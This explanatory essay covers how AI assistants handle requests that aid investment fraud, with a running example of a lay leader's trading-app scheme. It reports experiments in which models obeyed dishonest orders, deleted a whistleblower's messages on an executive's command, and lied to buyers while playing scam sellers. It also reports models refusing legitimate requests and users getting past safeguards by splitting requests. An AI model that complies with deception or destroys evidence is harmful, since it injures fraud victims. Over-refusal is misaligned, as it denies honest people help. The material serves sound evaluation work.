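Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied dishonest orders and the people and machines that receive them in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants saw the roll of a die and earned more if they reported a higher number. When they reported it themselves, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow,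 and to between 12% and 16% when they only had to choose a point on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The scale let people cheat without spelling out a lie. The lay leader could do something similar by asking an assistant to "make the March update reassuring", whereas he would have to type the false number to ask for a statement that the app earned 4% in March.

In later experiments, participants wrote orders in their own words for a person or a language model. Human agents carried out fully dishonest orders 42% of the time in the die task and 26% in a tax game, even though they could earn a bonus by obeying. GPT-4 carried them out 93% and 61% of the time. The researchers found only some evidence that people ask for more dishonesty from machines than from other people, so the clearer difference is in how often the agents obeyed.

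If a scheme needs three helpers and each independently agrees 42% of the time, all three agree about 7% of the time. If each agrees 93% of the time, all three agree about 80% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real accomplices risk prison and real organisers pick people they expect to agree. Still, a reluctant bookkeeper can hinder a scheme, and an obedient assistant removes that obstacle even if it doesn't praise anyone.

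Those models are now old, and more recent tests use different tasks. The results vary widely between models. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), nearly all the models tested rarely refused to take part in simulated fraud on a social network. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to obey the chief executive of an invented company. The executive then ordered them to delete the messages of an employee who had found fraud and been hurt. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never obeyed, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time.

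The most recent test is *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026). Ten models each played a seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The same model also played the buyer, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations. The table shows six of the models, with 120 conversations each.

| Model | Buyer paid in advance | What most often protected the other buyers |
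|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 99 | The model refused or warned the buyer (13) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | It agreed to payment on delivery (29) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | It agreed to payment on delivery (41) |
| Muse Spark | 58 | It warned the buyer (55) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | It agreed to payment on delivery (88) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | It refused (120) |

The total probably overstates how willing the models were to commit fraud. Their instructions did not include the word "scam" or the fact that the furniture would not arrive, so some models may have thought the job was honest. The buyers were also models and were easily persuaded. Still, in 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. In 16 conversations, Kimi also gave a guarded buyer an invented phone number, which was a lie whether or not the furniture existed,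 and the buyer paid in all 16.

### Why flattery is not the main fault

Models can recognise an investment fraud when someone asks for their opinion of it. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, had seven models and 1,201 people advise investors on 12 opportunities, some of them fraudulent. In their first replies, the models never endorsed a fraud, while people did 13% to 14% of the time. An investor's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' first warnings, though pressure later in the conversation weakened some of them, especially those of GPT-4o mini. Even then, the models almost never recommended the investment.

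Those models were advising the person who stood to lose money. Someone who intends to deceive others asks for a brochure instead. A model can write one without giving any opinion of the scheme, so the assistant has to refuse to write it.

Flattery and obedience have a common cause. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis links sycophancy to compliance with dishonest orders, because a system that goes along with questionable requests may attract more users than a stricter one. Either fault can also lead to the other within a single conversation. For example, an assistant that has spent a week calling the trading app a gift to the congregation has already supplied much of the wording for a misleading announcement.

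### What the law requires

In the United States, an offer can be a security even if nobody calls it one. Under the Supreme Court's test in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A fund that pools members' savings and trades them through the lay leader's app would almost certainly meet this test. If he kept each member's money in a separate account, he could still count as an investment adviser, and advisers are subject to their own licensing rules.

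Anyone who sells a security must register the offer or find an exemption. One common exemption allows private sales to wealthy investors and up to 35 others who can understand the risks. It doesn't allow general advertising, which might include a talk to a whole congregation. Another exemption allows a company to raise up to $5 million a year from the public through a registered crowdfunding website. Investment funds can't use it, but the lay leader might be able to use it to sell shares in the company that builds the app. States have their own rules, so he needs a lawyer before he takes deposits.

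An exemption from registration does not permit fraud. The main federal rule forbids false statements about facts that a reasonable investor would think important, and omissions that make other statements misleading. A regulator must normally show that the seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, although some provisions also cover carelessness. Selling an unregistered security without an exemption is illegal even if the seller is sincere.

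Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by false representation even if nobody believes him or pays him. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) lists three elements of the offence: the representation is false, the person makes it dishonestly, and he knows that it is or might be untrue or misleading. He must also intend to gain by it or to cause a loss. A false brochure could therefore be a crime before anyone pays a deposit.

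An assistant can't decide most of these legal questions from a chat and doesn't have to. It can ask what a document's recipients will believe and what they could lose if the document is wrong. Squire found that models which recognised the scam and took the money anyway usually considered only their own honesty. One reasoned that "I do intend to deliver", but that intention didn't protect the buyer.

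### Six requests

An assistant should refuse when a request involves deceiving people outside the conversation, concealing information from them or coercing them. The table applies this rule to requests the lay leader might make as his venture goes on.

| Request | Response | Reason | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for the app | Help | It misleads nobody, and it may show him that the plan can't pay | A version with no growth in membership |
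| A talk to the congregation | Help with conditions | Members will decide about their savings on the strength of it | A draft that states the risks, his fees and his lack of a track record |
| A promise of guaranteed returns | Refuse | He can't keep it if the app loses money | An accurate sentence about possible losses |
| Invented results | Refuse | Members would take them for real trades | A table of his practice trades, labelled as practice |
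| A script for silencing doubters | Refuse | It uses shame or fear to stop members from protecting themselves | Direct answers to their questions |
| A plan to pay old investors with new money | Refuse | New members would think they were buying into trading profits | A notice that stops deposits, and a list of what he owes |

The talk needs the most judgment. If he only wants volunteers to test the app with pretend money, the assistant can write the talk. If he wants deposits, it should first ask whether a lawyer or the regulator has confirmed that he may take them. The draft must then include a paragraph on the risk. He is free to delete that paragraph himself afterwards, but the assistant should decline to do it for him.

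A pitch can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a trading app gained 1% in each of 30 practice weeks and lost 2% in each of the other 20. It would be true to say that the app made money in 60% of weeks, but $1,000 would have shrunk to about $900. The assistant should give both figures or neither.

Made-up numbers have honest uses. If a designer needs figures to fill an unfinished screen, the assistant can supply them with fictional names and a "sample data" label, even though he could crop out the label. If he asks for the same screen with real members' names and no label, the purpose has changed and the assistant should refuse.

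An organizer who asks for help silencing doubters may have a real problem, such as one member who shouts through every meeting. The assistant can help the organizer write a rule that gives everyone three minutes to speak. It should not write a message telling a widow that her request for the accounts shows a lack of faith. If the assistant can also manage the group's forum, it may remove insults but should leave complaints about withdrawals that haven't arrived, since other members need to see them.

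By the last request he may be frightened rather than greedy, and he may call the payments a bridge until the market recovers. Borrowing from new investors to repay earlier ones can be lawful if the new investors know how their money will be used and the offer complies with the law, but his plan depends on their not knowing. The assistant should tell him this and refuse to write a notice blaming maintenance for the delay. Refusal alone would leave him with the same shortfall and no idea what to do about it. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) argues that models should also steer users towards lawful alternatives. In his case that means taking no more money, preserving the records and calling a lawyer that day.

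The same trigger applies to recruiting. The assistant can write an invitation to a shared house if the invitation names the leader and states the costs, the rules and how to leave. It should refuse to help keep recruits from learning who is in charge until they have moved in, or to design a "confession" exercise that collects secrets the leader could use against them.

### How developers' policies compare

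OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies have banned fraud and scams, and Anthropic's has also named pyramid schemes. These bans clearly cover invented results and the plan to pay earlier investors with money from new ones. They give less guidance on the talk to the congregation, where removing one paragraph would make the draft misleading.

Specific rules may also work better than general ones. Köbis and colleagues tried six ways of discouraging models from obeying dishonest orders, from a general reminder about ethics to an explicit ban on cheating in the task at hand. The explicit ban worked best, particularly when it appeared in the user's message. Rahwan points out that someone who wants to cheat won't add such a ban to their own request. The developer has to supply it instead, and could train and test a model on particular acts, such as describing new deposits as profit, and not only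 on the word "fraud".

### Honest community finance

Many honest groups also raise money among people who share a faith or a home country. In a rotating savings club, ten friends might each pay in $200 a month, and each month a different friend takes the $2,000. The first person to collect gets other people's money, as in a Ponzi scheme, but everyone knows where the money comes from, nobody expects a profit, and the club needs no new recruits. After ten months, each friend has paid in and taken out $2,000. The main risk is that someone collects early and stops paying, so an assistant can help by drafting a payout schedule and a rule for missed payments.

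Refusing to help with ordinary community fundraising would do real harm. A church building fund usually asks for gifts and promises no return. In a British community share offer, residents buy shares in a society that runs something such as the village pub. They may receive modest interest and may lose their money. An office cleaner who can't get a bank loan might raise her start-up money through a savings club.

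A tester can check for false alarms by pairing each honest request with a dishonest twin that differs in one fact.

| Honest request | Dishonest twin |
|---|---|
| A message reminding two club members that they haven't paid | A message telling the club that everyone has paid |
| An appeal for a new church roof | The same appeal, when a third of the gifts will secretly repay the pastor's debts |
| A share offer warning that buyers could lose their money | The same offer without the warning |
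| An invitation to a retreat that names its leader | The same invitation with the leader's name held back until guests arrive |

Helping with dishonest requests and refusing honest ones are both errors that matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dishonest. A strict assistant that refuses 95% of the dishonest requests and 40% of the honest ones stops 19 deceptions and turns away 392 honest people. A more discerning assistant that refuses 85% of the dishonest requests and 3% of the honest ones stops 17 deceptions and turns away about 29 honest people. The strict assistant therefore stops two more deceptions but turns away over 360 more honest people.

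Some evidence suggests that models can make this distinction. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against Russian professional codes of ethics, found that the models which declined more improper requests still helped with the matching legitimate ones. But the models in Powdthavee's experiment endorsed legitimate investments, such as index funds, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

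*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examined requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Models refused 75.4% of them, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience. In a high-control group, such a refusal could help the leader. If a member of the lay leader's house wants to break his rules by secretly phoning her sister, the assistant should help her, because she is escaping coercion.

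### Users who hide their purpose or switch models

A dishonest user can split his request into parts that look harmless. The lay leader might ask for a sample account statement for a training course, then for one in his app's colours, and then for help merging in a list of names. Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how well such disguises work by giving 14 models sequences of 12 prompts about romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. Most replies contained nothing a criminal could readily use. Disguising the purpose raised the replies' predicted usefulness by an average of 0.86 points on a six-point scale, but they usually still fell short of ready-to-use material.

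The tasks were different from Squire's, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. Mai and colleagues asked for tools and instructions for crime, while Squire's sellers only had to chat about delivery. A fraud that consists of friendly messages contains less that a model would refuse. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters, which flagged none of them.

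An assistant therefore has to consider each request in light of the earlier ones. In one of Mai and colleagues' tests, a model refused because the progression of questions suggested malicious intent, but in another run it answered the same prompt. If the lay leader starts a new chat for each part, the assistant can't see the progression. It can still ask which broker's records the figures come from. If he lies, he has to invent a source as well as a number.

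A swindler could also switch models. Squire's results suggest that if Grok refused to help him, he could find a model that would the same afternoon. Some people also run models whose safety training others have removed. In Mai and colleagues' tests, these produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of replies, compared with 5.6% across all the models. No developer's refusal norm can stop a determined swindler who has one of these on his own computer.

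Refusal probably does more to stop people who don't think of themselves as swindlers than those who do. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues changed the label on a setting from "maximize profit" to "maximize cheating", and people cheated substantially less. Explaining how the algorithm worked made no difference. An assistant that tells the lay leader "this would present new members' deposits as profit" labels his request in a similar way. Nobody has tested whether such a label stops real founders, but it would make it harder for him to believe, or claim in court, that he hadn't understood what he was doing.

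Refused requests also leave a record. OpenAI found the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, banned its accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. This kind of detection works best against groups that run many accounts and repeat themselves. It could easily miss a lay leader with a single account, so his members would still need to ask for the bank statements.
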